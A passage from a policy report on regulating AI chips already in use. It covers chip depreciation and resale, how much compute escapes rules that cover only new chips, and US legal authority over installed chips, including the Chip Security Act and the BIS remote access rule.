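### Falling prices and continued use

Most of the public argument about chip lifetimes is about money. Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. SpaceDaily reported that the investor Michael Burry and the technology policy researcher Mihir Kshirsagar both consider two or three years more realistic. If they are right, the companies are overstating their profits. Gil Luria of the financial firm D.A. Davidson warned in the same report that chips lose 85 to 90 per cent of their market value within three to four years.

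Better technology explains most of a price fall that steep. According to Epoch AI, computing performance per dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025. After three years at that rate, a new chip with the capacity of an H100 would cost 70 per cent less than the H100 did, and after four years 80 per cent less. A buyer would pay somewhat less for a used H100 than for the new chip, because the H100 is worn and uses more power.

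A chip that has lost 90 per cent of its value still computes as fast as it did when new. The accounting dispute is about how long a chip earns enough to justify its purchase price, whereas a regulator needs to know when it goes out of use altogether. If the first owner sells it, it stays in the installed stock. A hundred thousand H100s cost about $2.5 billion at $25,000 each. If they lose 85 to 90 per cent of their value, a second buyer could get them for $250 million to $375 million. A short commercial life could therefore make a regulator's work harder by moving legacy chips from a few large companies to many smaller owners.

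So far the first owners have had good reasons to keep their chips. The hourly price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). But in May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with about 300,000 H100e that xAI opened in 2024, and part of the newer Colossus 2. That deal is evidence against the expectation that companies would abandon their Hopper chips after two or three years.

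Electricity costs also favour keeping deployed chips running. An H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts, which costs about 13 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cooling and other overheads might bring this to 20 cents. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the price can fall a long way before an owner with enough power and space would switch it off.

An owner who is short of power can add capacity by replacing old chips. Nvidia's GB200 draws 1,833 watts, including its share of the server's power, and has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100. Replacing H100s with GB200s therefore raises a site's capacity by roughly three-quarters for the same power. Replacing A100s, launched in 2020, raises it about 3.6-fold. Sites with a fixed power supply are therefore likely to replace their oldest chips first, though the removed chips may go to another site.

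Even the A100 is still widely used. On 1 July 2026, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 41,208 of them in the clusters it tracks. It also projected that 15,327 research papers would cite the A100 in 2026, about as many as in 2025 and well above the 9,823 for the H100 and H200. Citations of the V100, which dates from 2017, were down 34 per cent. Papers appear months after the experiments and don't show how many chips the researchers used. Still, the pattern suggests that a generation of chips stays in general use for at least six years and is in decline by nine. That is longer than the lifespan used in the accounts and much longer than the one Burry assumes.

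### The cost of a later cutoff

Until the cutoff date, every sale adds to the legacy stock. If capacity doubles every T months, delaying the cutoff by d months multiplies that stock by 2^(d/T). A 24-month delay makes the stock about 11 times as large if the doubling time is seven months, about six times as large if it is nine months, and twice as large if it is 24 months. Starting from about 31 million H100e in mid-2026, the same delay would increase the legacy stock to roughly 200 million H100e at the nine-month rate or 330 million at the seven-month rate.

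The uncovered share on any later date rises by the same factor. If the stock doubles every nine months, a cutoff in January 2027 leaves 6 per cent of capacity uncovered in January 2030, while a cutoff in January 2029 leaves 40 per cent. When the stock grows fast, delaying the cutoff therefore leaves a much larger share uncovered.

A later cutoff also exempts better chips. If performance per chip keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, delaying the cutoff by two years means the best legacy chips will be about 2.6 times as fast. An owner would then need fewer than half as many to build a cluster of a given capacity, and a smaller cluster is easier to hide.

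These numbers matter when choosing between a weak control that is ready now and a strong one that needs years of engineering. At the nine-month doubling rate, waiting the 18 months to four years that CNAS allowed for developing secure mechanisms multiplies the number of uncovered H100e by 4 to 40. If the regulator requires the weak control in the meantime, most of those chips will at least have that. Waiting makes sense only if the weak control is close to useless or if requiring it would delay the strong one.

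### What an old cluster can still do

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so it would need 146 days to match that run. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $700 million.

A cluster of 100,000 H100e was the largest in the world in September 2024, when Colossus 1 reached that size. Epoch AI found that the record has since doubled every seven months, which would put it at about 1.3 million H100e by November 2026. A cluster of 100,000 H100e can still do a Grok 4-sized run in under five months, and it is only 0.3 per cent of the mid-2026 stock. If a rule left that whole stock uncovered and dilution then cut the uncovered share to 3 per cent, the surviving chips would be enough for about 300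 such clusters.

Cluster size limits what smaller owners can do. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would need about eight years for the same run, and many of its chips would fail before the end. Uncovered chips scattered among thousands of small owners are therefore much less useful for training than the same number of chips at a few large sites, unless someone buys up the small owners' chips and brings them together.

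Better algorithms let an old cluster do more. Let A be the number of months it takes for the computing needed for a given capability to halve. If a share s(t) of a legacy cluster's chips survives after t months, those chips can do work that would have taken s(t) × 2^(t/A) times the cluster's original capacity on the cutoff date. If A is 12 months and 9 per cent of the chips fail each year, after three years the cluster is equivalent to one about six times its original size. At that rate of improvement, half the remaining chips would have to fail each year to cancel out the gain.

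The falling cost of running models is direct evidence of such gains. Gomes cites Stanford University's 2025 AI Index Report, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30 per cent a year, which accounts for only a factor of two. The remaining factor of about 140 comes from price competition and from smaller, more efficient models and better software, both of which also work on old chips. Gomes points out that the cost of training has fallen less than the cost of running models. An estimate of A based on running costs would therefore be far too short for training.

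An owner of legacy chips may not need to train anything, though. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model in its index of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched what the best closed models had achieved six to seven months earlier. Running or adapting such a model takes far less computing than creating it. As long as developers keep publishing strong models, owners of old clusters will gain capabilities that they lacked the resources to develop themselves. But newer models can be too large for older chips to run quickly, because older chips have less memory and slower links between them.

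### Whether governing new chips is enough

Gomes's case for governing only new chips depends on the uncovered share falling, which it would do quickly at recent growth rates. Aarne and Petrie's case depends on owners with more computing power keeping their lead. A worked example shows how long that lead might last.

Suppose a dangerous capability requires 5 × 10²⁷ operations on the cutoff date, ten times as much as the cluster of 100,000 H100s can do in 146 days. If algorithms halve the requirement every 12 months and the owner replaces chips that fail, the old cluster will reach the capability in about 40 months, again with a run of 146 days. A governed site that starts at the same size but doubles its capacity every seven months, as the record for the largest site has done, will get there in about 15 months through added capacity and better algorithms. For the 25 months in between, only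 governed sites have the capability, and their operators and governments can prepare for its spread.

Whether 25 months is enough depends on the danger. If the capability is finding flaws in software, defenders can use the time to find and repair many of them. If it is designing a pathogen, defenders may need longer to develop and produce a vaccine, and they may not know which pathogen to expect. The uncovered share does not show when the lead runs out, and it can look reassuringly small at that point. With a nine-month doubling time, it would be about 5 per cent after 40 months, which is when the old cluster reaches the threshold.

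The case for governing new chips also assumes that the rule covers all of them. Some will come from makers outside the regime, and others will reach buyers who disable the controls. If 5 per cent of new capacity escapes the rule, the uncovered share can never fall much below 5 per cent. With a nine-month doubling time and no retirement, the uncovered share would be about 11 per cent after three years, and new chips would make up almost half of that. The chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 were about 3 per cent of the world's stock on Epoch's median estimate, so 5 per cent is plausible. After three or four years of fast growth, a regulator would gain more from preventing new chips from escaping the rule than from pursuing the remaining legacy chips, unless those legacy chips are gathered in large clusters.

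### When growth slows

All of these favourable results depend on fast growth after the cutoff, which no regulator can guarantee. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year and absorbing most of the operating profits of the companies leading the expansion. It saw no guarantee that spending would keep growing rapidly after 2026, though even flat spending would add to the stock for years. Dean also expected the supply of silicon wafers to cut the yearly growth in chip output from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold after 2027. With chips still becoming 1.35 times as efficient each year, production of computing power would double about every 16 months. If the stock grew at that rate, 35 per cent of it would remain uncovered two years after a cutoff.

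A rule can also slow growth. New chips may need an extra component or a security test, which makers may not be able to provide for every chip at first. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, and the memory itself limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A requirement that made packaging more complicated would therefore tend to reduce output directly. Some international proposals would deliberately restrict large-scale AI development, which would also weaken demand for chips.

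In the worked example, suppose the whole stock and the largest governed site both double only every 24 months. The governed site now takes 27 months to reach the dangerous capability, while the old cluster still takes 40. The lead shrinks from 25 months to 13, and the uncovered share when the old cluster reaches the capability is 32 per cent instead of 5. Slower growth weakens both reasons for leaving legacy chips alone, although it also gives the world more time before anyone has the capability, which may outweigh these drawbacks.

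Retirement would probably slow down at the same time. If new chips are scarce or come with unwelcome restrictions, old unrestricted ones become more valuable, and their owners have more reason to repair them. The rise in rental prices in 2026 shows how quickly a shortage can restore the value of older hardware. A regime that lengthens the doubling time T is therefore also likely to raise s(t), the fraction of legacy chips that survives.

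If an agreement stopped all production of AI chips, no covered chips would join the stock, and the uncovered share would stay at 100 per cent however many legacy chips failed. Legacy capacity would still decline, but at a failure rate of 9 per cent a year it would take more than seven years to halve. Better algorithms could make the remaining half more capable than the whole stock was on the cutoff date. An agreement meant to stop or sharply slow AI development therefore cannot rely on dilution and would have to control the chips that people already own.

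## What the law can require after a sale

An agreement to control chips that people already own needs legal authority over the owners. US export law, the basis for most existing chip rules, gives only partial authority, because it regulates chips mainly when they move or change hands.

### Duties that depend on an event

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the US chip controls, imposes obligations when one of three kinds of event occurs. For physical goods, an export is a shipment out of the United States, a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. The table applies these definitions to an operator outside the United States that lawfully bought 5,000 H100s.

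| What the operator does | Event under export law |
|---|---|
| Keeps running the chips for the same user and purpose | None |
| Sells 1,000 chips to another company in the same country | In-country transfer |
| Moves the chips to a data center in another country | Reexport |
| Switches the chips from commercial work to weapons design | In-country transfer (new end use) |
| Sends failed chips to the United States for repair and gets them back | Export, when the repaired chips leave |

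An operator that changes nothing may have no new obligations to the US government, however strict the rules for new chips become. Even end-use controls generally depend on a transfer, which is hard to identify if the operator was already doing the restricted work before the rule and continues it.

Event-based rules therefore reach legacy chips only gradually. If a tenth of these chips changed hands or moved to another country each year, a rule would reach 27 per cent of them in three years. The rule would also give owners who dislike it a reason not to sell or move their chips.

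Illegally exported chips are an exception. US regulations forbid anyone to sell, store, service or use an item they know was part of an export violation, so using a smuggled chip can itself be an offence. BIS relied on this prohibition in May 2025, when it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US law.

### The Chip Security Act as introduced

The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, would be triggered by the same events. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a nearly identical bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, that month. The Commerce Department would have to require, within 180 days of enactment, location verification on any covered chip "before it is exported, reexported, or in-country transferred". The bill defines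 covered chips by export classification, whatever their age, so an A100 from 2020 counts. But an A100 that stays in a Malaysian data center with the same user and use would never need the check.

Two other provisions also apply to chips that have not moved. Anyone who "has received" an export licence or similar authorisation would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtain credible information that a chip is not at the location named in the application, has gone to a different user, or has been the target of tampering. The wording includes licences that BIS granted before the Act. However, if a chip was sold to a country that required no licence, there is no application to check it against, and the exporter has no duty to look for problems.

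The bill would also let Commerce verify the ownership and location of any covered chip that "has been exported", and keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. These powers have no date limit, so Commerce could use them to take a census of legacy chips abroad. They seem to extend beyond chips that need a location check. An owner might argue that they cover only those chips, because they exist only for "carrying out this section", but the section also contains the reporting duty for past licensees. However, Commerce could demand the necessary information only from licence holders, and many current owners have never held a licence.

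### What later versions changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) moved the deadline from 180 days to one year. If the world's stock of computing capacity doubles every nine months, it will be about 60 per cent larger at the new deadline than at the old one. The draft also broadened the meaning of "chip security mechanism" to include periodic on-site audits and certifications by US-headquartered companies that control the chips. This helps with legacy chips because an inspector can audit even those that can't support a location check.

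The version of the Chip Security Act filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) in August still contained the word "before". The word had been removed by March 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill by 42 votes to none, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga. The committee's version covers any chip "that is exported, reexported, or in-country transferred", as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Huizenga kept that trigger in June, when he proposed adding the Act to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

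The better reading of the Act is that a chip still needs a future event to trigger the requirement. The phrase "that is exported" could be read to include an H100 already in a Malaysian data center, but the present tense counts against this. In *Carr v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a law punishing a sex offender who "travels" between states and fails to register did not cover journeys from before the law existed. Huizenga's amendment also uses "has been exported" in its verification provision, which suggests that its drafters knew how to include past exports when they wanted to. Dropping "before" mainly allows for audits and certifications, which take place after the chip arrives.

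The later versions weaken the reporting duty for legacy chips. The May 2025 bills would require past licensees to report credible evidence of diversion. Under the June 2026 amendment, Commerce "may" require a report when a security mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has illegally diverted the chip. A legacy chip that was never required to have such a mechanism could not trigger this report.

The June amendment still lets Commerce verify and record chips that "ha[ve] been exported". Its power to demand information now covers people involved in a chip's design, sale, distribution or physical security, as well as licence holders, but refers to chips "being exported". Commerce could therefore keep a register of legacy chips but might struggle to make their owners provide the information for it. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects that the register is optional and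 argues that it would help to verify compliance with a future treaty. For legacy chips, the register is probably more useful than the location requirement.

The amendment does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. It leaves other export control powers intact, so it does not stop Commerce from requiring such measures under any other authority it may have.

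By July 2026, the Act was in a package of amendments planned for the Senate's defence bill, according to a news report republished in *Tech* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). On 4 December, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the final package, with "minimal changes". Negotiators had not yet released that package and Congress had not passed it, so the wording on existing chips could still differ from Huizenga's amendment. The provisions to check in the final text are the trigger for the security requirement and the powers to verify chips and demand information about them.

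If the amendment's deadlines survive and the Act becomes law in December 2026, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require basic mechanisms. It could take until about December 2030 to require improved ones, and that requirement would apply only "at the time" a chip is exported, reexported or transferred.

### Other routes to an installed chip

A licence can bind a buyer after delivery. BIS can make a licence conditional on inspections, reports or limits on resale, and breaking a condition is an export violation. In 2024, BIS created a programme under which approved data centers accept on-site reviews in return for receiving chips without individual licences. Chips that needed no licence carry no such conditions.

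BIS can revise or revoke a licence without notice, but revoking it after delivery only stops further shipments. BIS probably could not add an inspection duty to chips already exported under a licence unless that licence reserved the power to do so. A regulator can avoid this problem by writing the power into licences now. For example, a licence could require the buyer to install approved firmware controls when they become available. Chips sold under that licence might then not need an exemption from a later mandate.

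Exporters generally have to keep records for only five years. Unless BIS extends that period, some companies can start discarding records of 2022 shipments in 2027, when a census would need them.

Governments can also regulate the services that keep old equipment working. The original version of the Match Act, a bill on chipmaking tools in the same defence package, would have stopped companies such as ASML from maintaining some machines already in customers' factories. Eastland reports that a softer version requires US permission instead. A similar rule for AI chips could cover repairs and replacement parts. It would hurt owners who can repair their own servers less than those who depend on the maker's support.

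Chipmakers can set terms through contracts. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make neoclouds outside the United States use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. According to Eastland, the software can show US government auditors where the chips are. A private contract avoids many of the legal limits on government, but Nvidia has little leverage over a customer that doesn't need more chips or support.

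A law can require people to register equipment simply because they have it. EU law already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for roughly 400 H100s, to report their energy use every year, including sites that opened before the requirement. The 2023 US executive order on AI similarly required companies that "possess" very large clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power, whether the owner had bought the chips before or after the order. It counted a cluster as very large if it was capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take about 100,000 H100s at 10¹⁵ operations a second each.

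A government can also regulate what operators do with their chips. The remote access rule of November 2026 does this for some foreign customers. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would go further by letting Commerce license remote access itself (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A duty could then arise without any chip moving or changing owners.

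### When US courts call a duty retroactive

The leading US test comes from *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf had lost a harassment case against her employer, and Congress created a right to damages while her appeal was pending. The Supreme Court refused to apply that right to conduct that predated it. Under its test, a court first asks whether Congress clearly specified that the law covers past conduct. If not, the court asks whether the law would impair rights people had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct or impose "new duties with respect to transactions already completed". If it would, the court presumes that the law does not apply to that conduct.

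A chip owner could argue that its purchase is a completed transaction. The government would answer that the duty concerns what the owner holds or does now. *Vartelas v. Holder* (2012) supports that answer if the rule addresses a present danger. The Supreme Court held that a 1996 law could not restrict a permanent resident's foreign travel based on his 1994 guilty plea. It distinguished that law from laws that bar people with criminal convictions from having guns, which address dangers that arise after the law takes effect. A limit on the future use of a large cluster resembles the gun laws.

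Agencies face a stricter version of this limit. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress expressly gives it that power. The government had issued a rule in 1984 that changed how it paid hospitals for care from 1981 onwards, and had used it to reclaim more than $2 million. Huizenga's amendment does not expressly give Commerce the power to make retroactive rules, so Commerce could not use the amendment to penalise a company for exporting a chip without a security mechanism in 2024.

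Justice Antonin Scalia noted in *Bowen* that a rule can apply only to the future and still spoil a past investment. He thought courts could strike down such a rule if it was unreasonable. That argument would be hard to make against an export rule, because the 2018 export statute exempts rules made under it from the ordinary procedure for challenging agency decisions as arbitrary. Huizenga's amendment would extend the exemption to the Chip Security Act. Owners could still bring constitutional claims or argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

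A separate doctrine, fair notice, prevents the government from punishing people under rules they could not reasonably have understood. In 1995, a federal appeals court canceled a $25,000 fine against General Electric over its handling of toxic waste. The court accepted the environmental agency's reading of its rule but found that the company could not have known of that reading in advance. A data center operator that relied on BIS's earlier advice about cloud services would have a strong defense for rentals from that period, but a much weaker one for rentals made after BIS published a clear new rule.

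The Constitution also requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. If the government physically takes chips, it almost certainly has to pay, since the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this protection covers movable goods as well as land. If it only restricts their use, courts usually decide whether it must pay by weighing the owner's financial loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the restriction. *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) closely resembles the case of chips that are already deployed. The Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, even those that traders had lawfully acquired before the ban, partly because the traders could still keep and exhibit them.

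### Duties to register, retrofit or stop using a chip

A duty to register existing chips is the easiest to defend. Owners must report the chips they hold today, and the rule can set a clear threshold and give them time to comply. The main risk is that the report reveals trade secrets, such as the size of an unannounced cluster. Huizenga's amendment applies the confidentiality rules of the 2018 statute, which should reduce that risk. A company cannot refuse to register smuggled chips by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination, because US courts give that privilege only to individuals.

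A duty to retrofit is also forward-looking if the owner has time to comply before any penalty applies, but its cost matters more. Installing firmware may cost little, whereas opening thousands of servers takes labour and interrupts paying work. Who owns the added device may matter too. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court found that New York had taken property by making landlords accept a cable company's permanent equipment on their buildings. It distinguished this from laws that make landlords install and own safety equipment, such as smoke detectors. A regulator would therefore face less legal risk by requiring owners to buy and control an approved security module than by attaching a government device to their servers.

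A rule requiring operators to stop using a chip is the most likely to lead to a takings claim. An operator that paid $200 million for its chips would lose most of their value if it could neither run nor sell them. But the government would still have a good chance of winning. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court warned that owners of movable commercial goods should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless. The government's case would be stronger if owners could still sell the chips to an approved buyer or use them for permitted work. Requiring a retrofit that older chips cannot support would raise the same problem as an outright ban.

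Many foreign owners could not bring a takings claim. In *Atamirzayeva v. United States* (2008), a woman sought compensation for her cafeteria in Uzbekistan, which she said local authorities had demolished at the request of the neighbouring US embassy. A federal appeals court rejected her claim because she had no substantial connection to the United States. A foreign operator whose chips and business are all abroad could lose for the same reason, though one with US subsidiaries or property might have a sufficient connection.

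### Chips inside the United States

Congress has more practical control over chips inside the country, but export law is of little use there. Huizenga's amendment does not direct Commerce to apply the Act's requirements to chips on US soil, and running a domestic cluster for domestic customers usually involves no export. This leaves out a large part of the stock of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing capacity in its dataset of large clusters.

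Congress could pass a separate law that requires registration or restricts use. The 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries relevant to national defence. The Act is a plausible basis for a registry but a weak one for ordering an owner to shut down its chips.

US owners can invoke all the constitutional limits, and inspectors may need a warrant if an owner refuses them entry. But inspectors can get one, and courts can enforce a fine. Against an operator abroad, the government may have an easier legal case but no practical way to enter the building. Huizenga's amendment also tells Commerce to clarify how its rules apply in countries with data localisation or privacy laws. Those laws could prevent a foreign operator from sending US officials information they want.

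### Duties under an international agreement

An international agreement could solve the access problem by having each government regulate the chips on its own territory. Because this authority doesn't depend on an export or transfer, Malaysia can order a Malaysian data center to register its chips and admit inspectors, no matter who sold the chips or when they arrived.

International law also does not generally prevent a treaty from covering existing equipment. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not normally apply to acts that took place, or situations that ended, before it came into force. A cluster that is still installed is a continuing situation, so the treaty can cover its owner's continued possession of it. Drafters should still name existing chips in the text, because a government that wants to protect its own stock will look for ambiguity.

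Each country would have to implement the agreement through its own law. In the United States, Congress would probably have to pass legislation, and owners would keep their constitutional protections. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, provides for a warrant when a site's owner refuses an inspection. In other countries, a foreign investor might seek compensation under an investment treaty if the government made it shut down a data center. A chip agreement could limit such claims between its members by specifying how it affects their existing investment treaties. It could also set out who pays for chips that owners have to give up.

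## Regulating the use of installed chips: the US remote access rule

Without such an agreement, the United States has to regulate chips abroad through its own export law. Its most direct attempt so far is the remote access rule, set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and restricts who may use certain chips after delivery, regardless of when they were delivered. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027, and BIS may still revise it.

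### BIS's case for the rule

Since November 2023, Chinese companies have needed a licence to obtain advanced US chips even through their foreign subsidiaries, but they could apparently still rent them. The National Law Review (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then joined the top ten importers of these chips, as new data centers there rented computing power to customers in China.

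The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that rented chips can do the same harm as purchased ones, because companies can use them to train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It therefore calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" on sales. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule aims to bring the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments.

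The argument is good on policy grounds, and it applies equally to old and new chips. A model trained on H100s that arrived in Malaysia in 2023 is no less capable than one trained on H100s that arrive next month. A rule limited to new shipments would have let Chinese companies keep renting all the chips already installed.

### The threshold

The new control, section 744.24 of the US export regulations, requires anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, to get a licence if they know the hardware is going to a data center that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP.

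A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. It therefore takes 758 H100s, or 95 servers, to exceed the threshold. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s would also exceed it. By the same formula, about 2,400 A100s would too.

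This threshold is low. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced, a customer could have received 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. Training mostly uses 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at about half its 8-bit speed. At 40 per cent of that 16-bit peak, 758 H100s need more than a year to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. The threshold makes more sense as a limit on running and adapting models, because these take much less computing than training a leading one.

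The threshold applies to each data center, and WilmerHale reads it as a total across all the covered companies that the site serves. Twenty small Chinese firms renting 40 H100s each would together exceed it. Operators cannot avoid it by dividing the work among several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single system, even if the link is only digital.

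However, a Chinese company could rent 7,000 H100s, 700 from each of ten unrelated operators, without taking any operator over the threshold. If the company used all ten sites to train one model, BIS could argue that the sites were linked. That would be harder to argue if each site ran its own copy of a finished model.

### The customers it covers

A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of 22 countries under US arms embargoes that includes China, Russia and Iran. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is covered even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

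Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the rule also covers indirect access, in which a customer from outside China trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A data center operator therefore has to know something about its customers' business.

The rule has one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to rank products and posts. A Chinese retailer can rent 5,000 H100s for this purpose if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. According to WilmerHale, the system must be designed and used exclusively for ranking, filtering or suggesting content. If the retailer also used the chips to write product descriptions, the exception would no longer apply.

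### What a seller has to know

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes being aware of a high probability of a prohibited use. A seller cannot protect itself by avoiding questions. BIS expects the seller to obtain details of how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knows of a prohibited use until the seller resolves the doubt.

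This works well for new chips because the seller can hold back the shipment until it gets an answer. No seller is asking about chips that are already installed. The operator knows which companies it bills but may not know whom they are working for, and it has less reason to find out if it isn't buying more hardware.

Anyone who supplies chips without a licence from 19 November onwards must also tell the recipient that starting a restricted use will require BIS's permission, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026). Owners of legacy chips bought them before this duty existed, so many may never have received such a warning.

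### How an installed chip comes under the rule

BIS applies its export rules to an installed chip by treating a new use of the chip as a transfer, even though a chip that stays in its rack does not seem to be exported, reexported or transferred.

The chip remains subject to US export rules after it leaves the United States. Foreign products with only a small proportion of controlled US parts are usually exempt from those rules, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says BIS does not allow this exemption when someone in the supply chain knows that the chips are for a restricted use. Putting an H100 in a foreign-made server therefore doesn't exempt the chip from the rule.

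BIS, as quoted by WilmerHale, treats any change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as an in-country transfer. When a data center first gives covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, BIS considers the chips transferred, even though they have not moved. Whoever makes the change, such as the owner or operator, must have a licence, even if they had no part in the original export.

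The argument is weakest on what counts as a change of use. An operator could say that its chips' end use was always renting out computing power, and that it had only found a new customer. BIS would reply that the customer's identity is part of the use, as it is when a chemical plant starts supplying a weapons programme. The rule's wording supports BIS, because it defines the restricted use by where the customers are headquartered. A court would still have to decide whether the statute allows BIS to define an end use that way.

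### Operators that already serve covered companies

If an operator crossed the threshold before 19 November and carries on as before, there is no change of use that BIS could call a transfer. The rule covers these operators separately, in section 744.24(b)(3). A data center that was already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so, or "face future export restrictions".

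WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition behind this requirement. An export licence normally permits something that would otherwise be illegal, and the rule does not explain what would be illegal about continuing an existing service. The stated consequence is a loss of future exports, not a penalty for a violation. The provision may therefore be less a legal prohibition than a condition for buying more US chips.

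BIS could carry out the threat fairly easily. The rule lets the agency inform individual companies that they need a licence to send specified items to a particular person or place, so it could name a data center that had failed to apply and then refuse licences for shipments there.

BIS also does not define "significant" for existing services. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests the word probably includes anything above 12 million TPP, since that is the threshold for the licence requirement. An operator with 3,000 H100s serving Chinese companies can therefore be fairly sure it needs to apply. An operator with 700 is probably exempt, but the rule does not confirm this. BIS could clarify this before the February deadline, because the comment period ends four weeks earlier.

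A shorter and simpler exemption covers chips already in transit on 19 November, which may proceed under the old rules if they arrive by 19 December. It protects companies that had committed to a delivery, but the limits on use still apply once the chips are running.

### BIS's claim about the 2023 control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also claims that some remote access has needed a licence for three years. Section 744.23(a)(3), which dates from its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), requires a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another covered country. Holland & Knight quote BIS as saying that this control "is not, and has never been limited" to cases where the entity receives the chips. BIS interprets it as also applying if the entity was the real purchaser, or if it was the main remote user, with more than 50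 per cent of a data center's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

The two controls affect data centers of different sizes. At a site with fewer than about 1,516 H100s, a single Chinese customer passes the 50 per cent mark before reaching the new 758-chip threshold. At a site with 100 H100s, for example, the customer passes the mark with 51 chips. At sites with more than about 1,516, the customer reaches the new threshold first.

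BIS says it is explaining existing law, but lawyers have treated its claim as a retroactive rule. The National Law Review notes that the 2023 text did not expressly mention computing services, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments contestable. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) concludes that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access.

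The best evidence against reading the wording to cover rentals is BIS's own advice that cloud services fell outside its regulations. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that the agency gave this advice in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a legal summary from the time of the 2023 rule, explained similar wording in a related provision as a way to stop Chinese firms from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. It did not suggest that the wording might cover rentals.

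BIS can answer that its guidance was about the service, whereas the 2023 control is about supplying the hardware. If a Malaysian company imports chips solely to serve one Chinese tenant, it is reasonable to say that it bought them "for" that tenant. This reading is much less convincing if the tenant uses 51 per cent of a site, since nobody could have derived a 50 per cent test from the words "for an entity". The requirement of fair notice would therefore make it hard for BIS to penalise an operator whose tenant exceeded 50 per cent in 2024.

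### Whether BIS has the authority

The broader objection is that Congress never gave BIS power over computing services. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power, and WilmerHale infers from this that the agency thought it needed the legislation. Congress has not enacted the bill, but BIS issued the rule anyway.

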